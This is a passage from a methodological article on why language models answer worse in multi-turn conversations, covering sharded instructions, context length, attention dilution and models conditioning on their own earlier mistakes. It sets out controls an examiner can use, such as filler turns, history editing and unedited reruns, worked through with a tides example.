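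Individual models again varied widely around the average. The strongest model Handa and Azad tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from .426 in FULL to .405 in CONCAT and .348 in SHARDED, so most of its 18% loss did come from spreading the task over several turns. Gemma-4-31B lost only 7% in total. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher in SHARDED than in FULL, but its scores were so low in every condition that the difference probably means little.

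When the models could also consult retrieved documents, unreliability rose by 47% from FULL to SHARDED, while the 90th-percentile score fell by only 1.9 points. The original experiment showed the same pattern with older models and a different kind of task. Newer models thus seem to lose less than the original 15 did, but one can't infer a particular model's loss from its age or strength.

### Whether a probe is like a shard

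All of these experiments withhold information that the answer needs. After receiving two shards of the snowball problem, the model can give the right answer only by luck. If it answers anyway, it may anchor on its wrong answer. Anchoring seems to cause much of the loss, since Laban and colleagues found much lower scores in conversations where the model attempted an answer early, and Huang and colleagues recovered part of the loss on the maths problems by leaving out the model's earlier replies.

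A probe is usually a complete question. When the questioner asks what would happen to the lunar tide if the Moon were twice as far away, the question supplies everything the model needs except the understanding being tested. The model has no reason to make an assumption that a later message will contradict.

Two other results suggest that withholding parts of the instruction matters more than the length of the conversation. Most of the tasks fitted within about 8,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), which is short for these models. Laban and colleagues also tested 31 complex instructions cut into two to eight shards. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with the whole instruction in one message to 49 with two shards and 71 with eight, so more than half of the increase came with the first cut.

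The most useful comparison for an examiner is a small translation test. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence German documents into English, given either whole (FULL) or two sentences per turn (SHARDED). They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference text. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in FULL and 42.1 in SHARDED, and GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9. Neither model did worse in SHARDED, so having several turns is not enough to cause the drop. Each new pair of sentences can be translated more or less on its own, whereas a new shard of the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

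The test used BLEU, which is poor at detecting faults that run across a document, such as a term translated one way at the beginning and another way at the end. An examiner looking for contradictions would care about that kind of fault. The test also involved only two models, both from the same company.

Interrogations contain both kinds of question. The probe about the doubled distance resembles a pair of sentences to translate, because the model can answer it without looking back. The question about the runner in saturated air is more like the snowball problem, because the answer depends on a detail from an earlier turn. A questioner who adds conditions to a case one at a time unintentionally recreates SHARDED and can expect some of the same loss. Putting all the conditions into each probe makes the interrogation much less like SHARDED.

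Models can still answer badly late in a conversation when each question is complete. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) provides some evidence of this from real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 on the first question to 47.3 on the third. These falls are large, but a patient's second question differs from the first and may well be harder. Like a failure late in an interrogation, the falls could come from the conversation or from the question itself, so they can't be used to estimate how much of such a failure the conversation caused.

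### Why 39% is not a discount

An examiner can't tell from either experiment how much to correct a model's score on a set of probes about tides. Using the 39% as a rough correction would mean dividing the score under questioning by 0.61 to estimate what the model would have scored without the conversation. A model that answered 60% of the probes correctly would then get 98%, but with the 17% from Handa and Azad it would get 72%. Dividing by 0.61 would also give 82% to a model that guessed on yes-or-no probes and got half of them right, and more than 100% to any model that got more than 61% right.

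Even the right average would not show how much to discount a particular failure. If two models fail the same probe in a multi-turn conversation and only one of them also fails it in fresh contexts, a 39% discount would be too large for that model and too small for the other.

The loss can also exceed 39%. The simulated user seldom tells a model that it is wrong, whereas an examiner may deliberately object to an answer. The small Llama model in Dutta and colleagues' experiment lost far more than 39% when it faced repeated contradiction.

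An examiner can reuse the design of these experiments, which give the same model the same content in two forms and repeat both many times. The 39% figure is a good reason to run that comparison on the probes in question, but it cannot replace the comparison.

### Training models for longer conversations

If the loss comes from how a model handles a conversation and not from what it knows, training in conversation should reduce it without teaching the model more about the subject. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever earns a reward. They gave small Qwen models maths and programming problems in shards and rewarded a correct final answer. In about a tenth of the conversations, they held back some of the shards and rewarded the model only if it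 declined to answer because the problem was not yet solvable. The conversations began short and grew to five shards as the model improved.

The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Task | CONCAT, before | CONCAT, after | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.4 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| Python functions | 60.0 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| Database queries | 76.0 | 77.6 | 46.1 | 63.2 |
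| Tool calls | 99.0 | 97.4 | 48.5 | 52.3 |

Before the training, the model kept on average 62.6% of its CONCAT score when the shards came one at a time. Afterwards it kept 75.1%, so the training closed about a third of the gap overall, with about two thirds closed in maths and less than a tenth in tool calls.

When rewarded only for correct answers, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from keeping 58.8% of its CONCAT score to keeping 64.3%. Also rewarding abstention in a tenth of the conversations raised this share to 71.9%, but rewarding it in half of them lowered the share to 27.4%, because the model learned to decline problems it could have solved. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the answers of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, left its share almost unchanged at 62.7%.

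The training raised Qwen3-8B's average SHARDED score by ten points but its average CONCAT score by only half a point. The model must therefore have had most of the ability behind the ten-point gain before this training. The training included no database queries, yet it closed about half of the gap on them, which supports this reading.

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) proposes another remedy, canonical-context distillation, also for Qwen models. Distillation trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or its own outputs under better conditions. Here the better condition is a standard arrangement of the same evidence. Li, Li and colleagues class the method among those that reduce harmful carry-over from earlier turns. If the model copies its own outputs, the training can hardly add subject knowledge, because the model is learning to do in conversation what it already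 does with the standard arrangement.

When examiners compare models by questioning them, a higher score may reflect more training in conversation rather than a better grasp of the subject. Suppose an examiner had questioned Qwen3-8B before and after Li, Chen and colleagues trained it, and had revealed the conditions of each case bit by bit. The answers would probably have improved after the training, and the examiner might have reported that the model now understood more, although it had mainly become better at waiting for information. Two different models may differ in the same way.

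An examiner also cannot assume that a model with such training no longer needs a fresh-context test. Two thirds of Qwen3-8B's gap remained after the training. Learning to wait is of little use when a probe is already complete, so the training may help less in an interrogation than it does with shards.

The training may also change how a model fails. After it, Qwen3-8B abstained in 73.4% of the conversations that lacked necessary information, up from 33.5%. A model with this habit may respond to a probe by asking for more details. If asked whether sweating will cool a runner, it may ask how humid the air is, as someone who understood evaporation would. It may also ask for details that make no difference, because asking is safer than answering. The examiner can usually tell these cases apart by supplying the detail and repeating the question.

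## Controlling for length and for forgotten turns

An examiner who puts all the conditions of a case into the probe avoids the main problem with shards. But the earlier turns are still in the model's input, where they may cause the model to overlook a remark needed for the answer, or to reason worse just because the input is longer. Researchers have mostly studied these problems with long documents, so the examiner has to judge how well the results apply to a conversation of a few thousand tokens.

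### How other text weakens a remark

Context dilution follows from the way language models read. To produce each new token, a model gives every token in its input a weight, and researchers call this weighting attention. The weights add up to one, so a useful token's share tends to fall as the text grows, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes this share as

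$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $s^*$ is the score the model gives the useful token and the $s_j$ are the scores of all the others.

Suppose the useful token scores 10 and 3,000 others score 0. The useful token then has a weight of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the useful token gets 88% of the attention. Another 3,000 irrelevant tokens would lower its share to 79%, but one extra token that also scores 10 would lower it to 47%. Real models compute many such weightings at once, with more varied scores, but one token with a similar score can still do more harm than pages of irrelevant text.

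The position of information in a prompt may matter too. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which made this idea well known, found that accuracy peaked when the key evidence was at the beginning or end of a long prompt, according to Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni's *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026). *FocuSFT* (2026) describes the same bias in attention, which favours both ends of the input whether or not they are relevant. But in *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, the position of a sentence made no notable difference to how well 18 models found it in long texts.

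Laban and colleagues looked for the effect across turns. In their summarising task, the user supplies new documents at each turn and the model updates a summary with citations. Second-turn summaries cited documents from the two turns almost equally. In eighth-turn summaries, 20% of citations went to documents from turn 8 and only 8% each to those from turns 2 and 3.

An even split would have given each turn about 12%. Turn 1 received 13%, so the first documents got roughly an even share, while those just after them got about a third less. These are averages over many models, and the effect was weaker in the stronger models. The documents made this the longest of the tasks, at up to 20,000 tokens. The loss of middle turns is a reason to be careful with a condition mentioned once at turn two, but the percentages don't measure how often a model would miss a one-sentence condition in a short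 interrogation.

### Whether length does harm by itself

A model can apparently find everything it needs in a long input and still do worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put essays between the facts of a problem and the question about them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without a mistake, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

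The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Llama and the similarly small Mistral 7B still lost accuracy on every task. Moving the facts next to the question did not prevent the loss either. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the filler, which hid it from the model's attention but left the facts and the question as far apart as before.

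Liu disputes that blank space and masking are fair ways to isolate the effect of length. Masking leaves a long gap between positions, which doesn't occur in training. When the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a code number in 32,000 tokens of neutral text, its score barely fell when the text was visible, but fell by 46 percentage points when the same text was masked. Blank space can also lower scores. On multiple-choice questions, the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Du and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate the effect of length. However, Liu did not test neutral text on these questions beyond 4,000 tokens, and accepts that length may still impair reasoning.

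Liu attributes the errors to competition between similar statements. When the text contained other statements in the same form as the one with the code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more. Statements that gave a different code for the same thing caused most of the drop. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models were right 97 to 100% of the time without such a contradiction and 25 to 52% of the time with at least one.

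When the input gives two codes for the river, nothing in it shows which one the experimenter counts as correct, so part of the loss comes from guessing that no reader could avoid. Statements that shared only the form did little harm in these short inputs.

Chroma's distractors are a fairer test because a careful reader can rule them out. The model had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. Even one distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. An interrogation about tides produces many similar distractors, since every turn may add another claim about how a change in distance affects a tide. Three thousand tokens of these claims could lower performance more than a much longer conversation about the weather.

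### What a few thousand tokens can cost

Six turns with 300-word replies total roughly 2,500 tokens, a length that newer models usually handle well. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests models as agents, most scored above 70% at 8,000 tokens, and Claude 4.5 Opus reached 96%. Scores began to diverge at around 32,000 tokens. *CL-bench* (2026) found that all its models did worse with longer material, but longer material also gives a model more to learn. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), which tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 among others, leading models did well on several basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but performance collapsed on harder tasks.

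Laban and colleagues' 39% loss came mostly from tasks of under 8,000 tokens, and length can explain only a small part of it. GPT-4o's score fell 26 points, from 93.8 to 67.9, when it received school maths problems in shards. It fell 7 points when Du and colleagues added 7,500 tokens of blank space to problems from the same benchmark. The two experiments differ in other ways, and blank space may itself lower scores, so 7 points is only a rough guide to the effect of length. Li and colleagues also found evidence against length as the explanation. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with neutral text, scores rose by the same amount whether the replacement was short or as long as the original.

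The examiner should still measure the effect, because small models can be much more sensitive. By about 7,000 tokens of essays, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list had fallen by more than half.

The loss may also stop growing after a few turns. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far the word probabilities of two Llama 3.1 models and a Qwen 2 model departed from those of GPT-4.1. In simulated customer conversations, the gap levelled off within about ten turns, and reminders of the customer's goal reduced it. This is encouraging, but distance from GPT-4.1 doesn't measure correctness, and the gap may already be large by the time it levels off.

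In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found an even earlier plateau in a different kind of task. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh context or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The earlier verdicts shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five turns had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model's verdict varied in a fresh context. Earlier turns are therefore likely to matter most for probes that the model only sometimes gets right.

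### Putting filler before the probe

The most direct control for length is to ask the probe question after an unrelated conversation of the same length. Suppose the sixth question in the tides interrogation is what would happen to the tidal force at the surface if the planet were twice as wide. The examiner asks it under three separate conditions: in a fresh context, after the five real turns, and after five turns about an unrelated task such as editing a cover letter. The filler should match the real conversation in number of turns and tokens. The examiner can write or record the filler replies once and reuse them, so every run has the same history.

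Let $h$ be the real history and $f$ the filler. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$P(q\mid\varnothing)-P(q\mid h)=\big[P(q\mid\varnothing)-P(q\mid f)\big]+\big[P(q\mid f)-P(q\mid h)\big].$$

The first bracket estimates the effect of having any conversation of that length before the probe, and the second estimates the effect of this conversation's content. If the model answers correctly in 90% of fresh contexts, 85% of runs after filler and 50% of runs after the real turns, length accounts for about 5 points of the 40-point drop. The other 35 could come from related text, pressure or the model's own mistakes, and the filler control can't separate these.

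Filler that looks neutral can usually still affect a model's answers. Neergaard and colleagues asked three small models factual questions either alone or after 5 to 20 earlier turns. In one condition, those turns contained only procedural confirmations unrelated to the subject. The confirmations lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in the shorter conversations but raised it by the twenty-first turn, while DeepSeek-7B improved throughout. They also changed how often the models answered "I don't know", so an examiner should record abstentions separately from wrong answers. In Temkit's experiment, even histories that were half "yes" and half "no" shifted verdicts towards "no".

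The style of the filler also matters. The models Chroma tested did better when the sentences around the target were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Random sentences would make a strange conversation, so it is better to use two or three ordinary but unrelated conversations as filler. If the results differ between them, something other than the filler's length is affecting the results. The examiner can also ask a few easy questions after each filler to see whether it disrupts answers the model normally gets right.

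Unrelated filler may also be too easy to ignore, since nothing in the cover letter could be mistaken for a fact about tides. A second version of the filler can discuss how harbours schedule ships around high water, which adds related text without answering the probe or contradicting the explanation. If only this version lowers the score, related text is probably distracting the model. If it raises the score, it may have given the model a useful cue, and the examiner should choose another topic.

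### Asking the same probe early and late

An easier control is to ask the probe at turn two in some conversations and turn seven in others. The examiner should not ask it twice in one conversation, because the model can then copy its first answer. The probe must also be self-contained, because at turn two the model will not have seen any background given in later turns.

If the model does worse on a late probe than on an early one, something in the intervening turns did harm, but not necessarily their length. If it does no worse, the intervening questions may have offset a real loss by leading the model to work out part of the mechanism. The examiner may also wrongly conclude that the conversation is harmless if the first probe comes too late. In Temkit's experiment, the effect of earlier turns was complete by turn five, so the model would do equally badly on probes at turns five and ten.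 A fresh-context run guards against this mistake.

### Restating the explanation inside the probe

If the model has lost track of an earlier remark, repeating the remark should help. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating shards. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier shards at every turn. RECAP is an ordinary SHARDED conversation with one more turn at the end, in which the user restates all the shards. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

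| Model | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP | FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 86.8 |

For GPT-4o, SNOWBALL recovered about a fifth of the loss and RECAP about half. Forgetting may account for less than RECAP suggests, because the final turn also signals that the earlier answers were wrong and gives the model another attempt, which can raise but not lower a score that counts the best attempt. With all the information in the latest message, GPT-4o still scored 16 points below FULL. Something other than forgotten shards must have caused the remaining loss, and an obvious candidate is the model's earlier answers, which were still in the history.

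In an interrogation, restating the mechanism can also act as a hint. To measure the hint's effect, the examiner can ask the probe with and without the restatement in a fresh context, where the model has nothing to forget. The success rates might look like this.

| | Probe alone | Probe with restatement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| After five real turns | 40% | 85% | 45 points |

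The restatement adds 20 points as a hint. The other 25 points of the gain after the real turns suggest that the model had failed to use what it had said earlier. This subtraction is unreliable when accuracy on fresh probes is close to 100%. A model that answers 95% of them correctly can gain only five points from the restatement, which makes the hint look weaker than it is.

The comparison also requires a probe that makes sense without the restatement. If the probe depends on a condition from an earlier turn, such as the saturated air around the runner, the examiner should simply repeat the condition.

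The examiner should be more careful about repeating the model's own claims. If the model wrongly said at turn three that doubling the Moon's distance cuts the tide to a quarter, repeating the figure puts the error in the newest message and seems to endorse it. Leaving the figure out avoids this, although the model can still find it in the history.

A model can also do the restating itself. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B recite the relevant facts from a long input and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised its score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the recitation is accurate. In an interrogation, the model may recite its own mistake along with the questioner's facts, and the fresh context then contains the mistake too.

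## Controlling for the model's own earlier answers

In the tides example, the model answers at turn three that the lunar tide would fall to one quarter. The software then sends that figure back with every later question, without marking it as doubtful. Developers train language models largely to continue text in the most likely way, and text that gives a figure as "one quarter" rarely changes it to "one eighth" later. The model may therefore reason from its error as if it were established fact.

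### Answering too early

Laban and colleagues sorted their SHARDED conversations by how early the model first attempted a full answer. The average score rose steadily from 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation to 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. These figures cover only the Python and maths tasks, because on the other four tasks the models nearly always attempted an answer at the first turn. The researchers suggest that a model answering early has to guess at the missing information, and that its guesses then conflict with what the user says later.

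The answers also grew longer with each attempt, which Laban and colleagues call answer bloat. By the end of a conversation, they were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the same instructions in a single message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer in SHARDED than in FULL (850 characters versus 668). Models seem to keep parts of earlier drafts that are no longer needed.

The scores do not prove that answering early causes failure. The comparison mixes different instructions, and some of them may both lead a model to answer early and be harder to solve. The experiment's rules could also produce part of the pattern. A right answer ends the conversation, so a successful first attempt always falls on the last turn. Laban and colleagues describe the position of the first attempt as a share of the conversation's turns. If they counted only the turns that took place, every conversation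 that succeeded at the first attempt went into the last fifth and raised its average.

The evidence on length is a little better. Models solved fewer instructions in SHARDED than in FULL, and the ones they still solved were probably easier and should need shorter programs. Laban and colleagues also compared conversations with the same model and instruction. The fifth with the shortest replies scored an average of 40.7, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. Difficulty can't explain that gap, but the longer replies may be a result of the conversation going badly rather than the cause.

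### Defending a claim and then rejecting it

A model may defend a false claim even though it can recognise the claim as false. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, using the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available at the time. They asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and justified the answer afterwards. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it correctly said no.

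The researchers showed each model its own false claims in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They call the original mistakes snowballed hallucinations, because the model seems to have invented a supporting claim only to stay consistent with the first word of its answer. These mistakes occurred within single replies, but an earlier turn could have the same effect.

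The percentages may overstate how well the models did. All the claims were false, so a model that tends to answer "no" would have rejected most of them even if it couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones. An examiner who uses this kind of check should include true claims too.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced the errors. Both models answered all the senator questions correctly. But about 95% of the remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because a mistake in the reasoning could lead to further false claims, just as a hasty "yes" could.

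### Whether one mistake makes unrelated mistakes likelier

In the cases so far, the later mistakes followed from the earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a history of mistakes also makes new, independent mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

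The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, so they could choose how many were wrong. They then checked the model's answer at turn 100 and counted it as right if the model had added the correct number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, the largest models without hidden reasoning were almost always right at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, both in these models and in smaller ones.

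If this happens with explanations, a model that has said "one quarter" may become more likely to get the planet's width wrong too, although the first error implies nothing about width. The examiner could not detect this by working out which later answers depend on that error. However, five turns about tides are very different from a hundred turns of adding numbers, and the experiment does not estimate the effect in so short a conversation.

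Reasoning models seemed unaffected by their own earlier errors. When Sinha and colleagues turned on hidden reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. The models also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them think about each turn afresh. Their new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers.

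This appears to contradict Laban and colleagues, who found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance in SHARDED as the other models, but the tasks differ. In the addition task, the model has the dictionary and all the words, so it can ignore its old answers and work out the total. In SHARDED, a model that is still missing a shard can only ask or guess, and the reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, which left more room for guesses.

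The choice of models may also matter, but it probably doesn't explain everything. Huang and colleagues recovered part of the loss on sharded maths problems by leaving out earlier replies, and the models they tested included a small Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on. A reasoning model may well be less affected by its own earlier mistakes when each probe is self-contained, because it can start again from the question. The examiner still has to check this for the model being interrogated.

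Asking the model to check its earlier answers is no substitute for editing them. When Sinha and colleagues tried such checks, Gemma 3 models did better in the early turns, but their long checks used up the available input sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Asking for a check may still be worthwhile in a short interrogation, where the early gain is more relevant, but confirmation from the model doesn't show that its answer is independent of the history.

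### What happens when the earlier replies change

History editing gives much better evidence than any of these correlations, because the experimenter decides what changes. Huang and colleagues compared five ways of keeping the history in 350 real conversations:

- all earlier messages;
- the user's messages with a one-sentence summary of each reply;
- only the previous turn;
- the user's messages with a placeholder for each reply;
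- no earlier messages.

GPT-5 judged the resulting replies. Summaries often did better than the full history, and the previous turn alone often did about as well. Leaving out all of the model's earlier replies lowered quality modestly, while deleting the whole history lowered it a great deal for all four models tested. Most of the users' messages were follow-ups, and about half of those gave no concrete instruction that a model could follow without the earlier conversation.

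One of their examples closely resembles an interrogation. A user asked why RMSProp, a method of training neural networks that takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large, helps. The user then probed further, asking whether the method would stop the network from quickly reaching the right solution if it were far away in some direction. With the full history, the model gave an eight-point list that mostly answered the first question again. With one-sentence summaries, it addressed the second question. An examiner who read only the list might have concluded that the model could not apply its explanation.

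In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues measured the effect of earlier replies on tasks with checkable answers. They took finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate the last reply. The average score over 2,973 conversations rose from .550 to .577. On a smaller set of 264, the gain was .069 with the single word and .068 when they repeated the word to match the original length.

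The average change was small, but results varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by .223 on tool calls and fell by .133 on Python functions. DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149 on average over all the tasks, while the other four models gained. The tasks may differ because an unfinished program is a useful draft, whereas a tool call with guessed details is mostly a source of error.

Removing replies can also make the user's messages harder to understand. In Laban and colleagues' set-up, which Li and colleagues adopted, the simulated user may answer a model's question with a plain "yes". Once "Acknowledged" has replaced the question, the conversation no longer shows what the "yes" was answering.

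An experimenter can also correct a reply instead of removing it. In *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) used chains of questions in which a date carries over from one question to the next. For example, the first question might be who the UK's prime minister was in 2012, and the second who the deputy prime minister was "at that time". They ran the chains with the model's own earlier replies, with correct answers in place of those replies, and with no history. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, for three of the nine models tested.

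| Model | Earlier replies corrected | Model's own replies | No history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 44.1 | 29.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 22.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.6 | 18.8 | 12.5 |

All nine models did best with corrected replies and worst with no history. The low scores with no history are unsurprising, since a phrase like "at that time" is unclear without the earlier question. The gain from correction is harder to interpret, because correct replies remove the model's mistakes but also show what form of answer the test expects, and in some chains a later answer depends on earlier ones. Most of the models were also small or are now old. The results support correcting a reply rather than deleting the whole history, but they overstate how much harm the model's own mistakes did.

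### Changing one reply at a time

Replacing all the replies does not show which of them mattered. Li and colleagues therefore chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse in SHARDED than in FULL. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged, and resent the user's later messages so that the model wrote new replies from that point on. They repeated this for every reply except the last, starting from the original conversation each time.

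In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these edits raised the final score. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm. The edited reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no effect on the result, so an examiner can't assume that the most recent answer caused the problem.

These figures need a comparison because the edited conversations contain a changed reply and also give the model another try. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by running an unedited replay on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, in which they kept the original reply but still had the model rewrite everything after it. The final score was .085 higher with the edit than without it. Of 219 edits, 57 gave a better result than the unedited replay, 35 a worse one and 127 the same.

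Editing a single reply therefore still has an effect after this comparison, at least for this model, but the effect is modest. Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised the score by .358 over an unedited rerun of the last reply. That is far more than the .027 gain for conversations in general, as expected, since the researchers selected these 40 for having gone wrong.

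### Why failures improve when someone reruns them

Suppose an examiner asks a model 100 probes once each. The model always fails 20 of them and gets each of the other 80 right three times in four. On the first run, it fails those 20 and, on average, 20 of the others. The examiner reruns these 40 failures with nothing changed. The model again fails the 20 it always fails, but it now gets, on average, 15 of the other 20 right. So 37.5% of the failures have recovered by chance, and an examiner who had edited the history before the rerun might have attributed the recoveries to the edit.

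More generally, if the model answers probe $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, the expected share of failures that recover on an unchanged rerun is about

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

The share is the expected number of probes that fail once and then succeed, divided by the expected number that fail the first time. It is zero only if every probe either always succeeds or always fails.

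Successes can also change on a rerun. In the example, 15 of the 60 initial successes would become failures, so the total stays at 60. An examiner who reruns only the failures never sees this. When Li and colleagues replaced all earlier replies, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so the net gain of 108 successes, or 5.6% of the conversations, is a better measure of the edit's effect than the roughly half of failures that became successes.

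Trying many edits makes lucky recoveries even more common. The 237 conversations had about six edits each. If every rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the edit, the chance of at least one success in six would be $1-0.9^6$, or 47%. Luck may therefore explain much of the finding that 63.7% of conversations had a helpful edit, and the comparison with unedited replays is much stronger evidence.

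Results vary by chance even at temperature 0. When Li and colleagues repeated the most influential edit in each of 60 conversations at that setting, only 43 of the edits gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

Huang and colleagues used a second model to find 96 cases in which GPT-5.2 carried over a false fact, faulty code or an outdated reading of the task from an earlier reply. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text, all 96 cases disappeared. However, they compared the new replies with the originals rather than with reruns that kept the history unchanged, so some of the cases might have disappeared anyway. A model also can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there. The result is good evidence that the conversation's length alone did not cause these errors, but it doesn't show that the new replies were correct.

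The unedited rerun has to repeat the same turns as the edited one. Suppose the model mistakenly answers "one quarter" at turn three in only one conversation out of ten. An examiner who suspects the explanation at turn one replaces it and reruns the conversation from turn two. Even if the original explanation was harmless, the model will now answer "one eighth" nine times out of ten, and the rest of the conversation will go well. Rerunning only turn five with the original history would not reveal this, because that history still contains the mistake. The examiner must also rerun turns two to five with the original turn one.

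### Three edits to the tides conversation

All versions should start from the same saved point in the conversation. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a tool for programmers that saves a conversation and runs separate branches from it. Branched conversations scored only 2.5% higher for quality than ordinary ones, but an examiner needs branches mainly to keep one version from affecting another.

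**Removing the replies.** To test whether "one quarter" caused the failure at turn five, the examiner can start by replacing the model's answer at turn three with "Acknowledged". The questioner repeated the figure at turn four, and the model relied on it in replying that the Sun's tide would be nearly twice as large, so the examiner also has to reword that question and replace that reply. The question at turn five, whether "that" is right, then refers to nothing. The examiner could instead state that the Sun's tide is now about 46% of the Moon's and ask how the two would compare if the Moon were twice as far away. The right answer is that the Sun's would be nearly four times as large.

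The comparison must use the same reworded questions, with the model's two replies left in. If the model answers correctly in 6 of 20 runs with its old replies and in 17 of 20 without them, removing the replies has raised its success rate from 30% to 85%, a gain of 55 points. Comparing the 85% with the single conversation that failed would overstate the gain as 85 points. If the model mostly says "nearly twice" in both versions, the slip did not cause the failure, and a poor grasp of the mechanism becomes more likely.

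**Correcting the replies.** The examiner changes the reply at turn three to "one eighth" and the reply at turn four to "nearly four times", then changes the questioner's figure to match. The new replies should not explain why, because an explanation would teach the model the mechanism being tested. The old question at turn five no longer works as a probe, since the history now contains the answer. The examiner should ask about something else, such as the planet twice as wide, where the tidal force doubles.

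If the model gets this right more often after the correction, the slip was probably also harming answers that didn't depend on it. However, "one eighth" may also be a hint, so the examiner should ask about the width in a fresh context, with and without that figure. Asking about three times the distance would be a poor probe, because a model that sees one eighth for twice the distance can guess one twenty-seventh from the pattern. The question about width is safer, because a model that has only learned to associate doubling with a factor of eight may wrongly say that the force becomes eight times as large.

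The examiner can present the model's earlier explanation as someone else's. In a fresh context, the examiner writes that a student explained the tides as a difference in pull and concluded that doubling the Moon's distance would cut the lunar tide to a quarter, then asks the model whether the conclusion follows. This keeps the explanation and the mistake but no longer presents them as the model's own. Zhang and colleagues' check is the nearest precedent, although they gave the model bare claims without attributing them to anyone.

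A model may find fault with a student's work merely because students make mistakes. The examiner should therefore also present the same explanation with "one eighth" as the conclusion. If the model rejects the "one quarter" version in 18 of 20 runs and accepts the "one eighth" version in 17 of 20, it can tell them apart. If it rejects both in 18 of 20, it is probably rejecting the explanation regardless of the conclusion.

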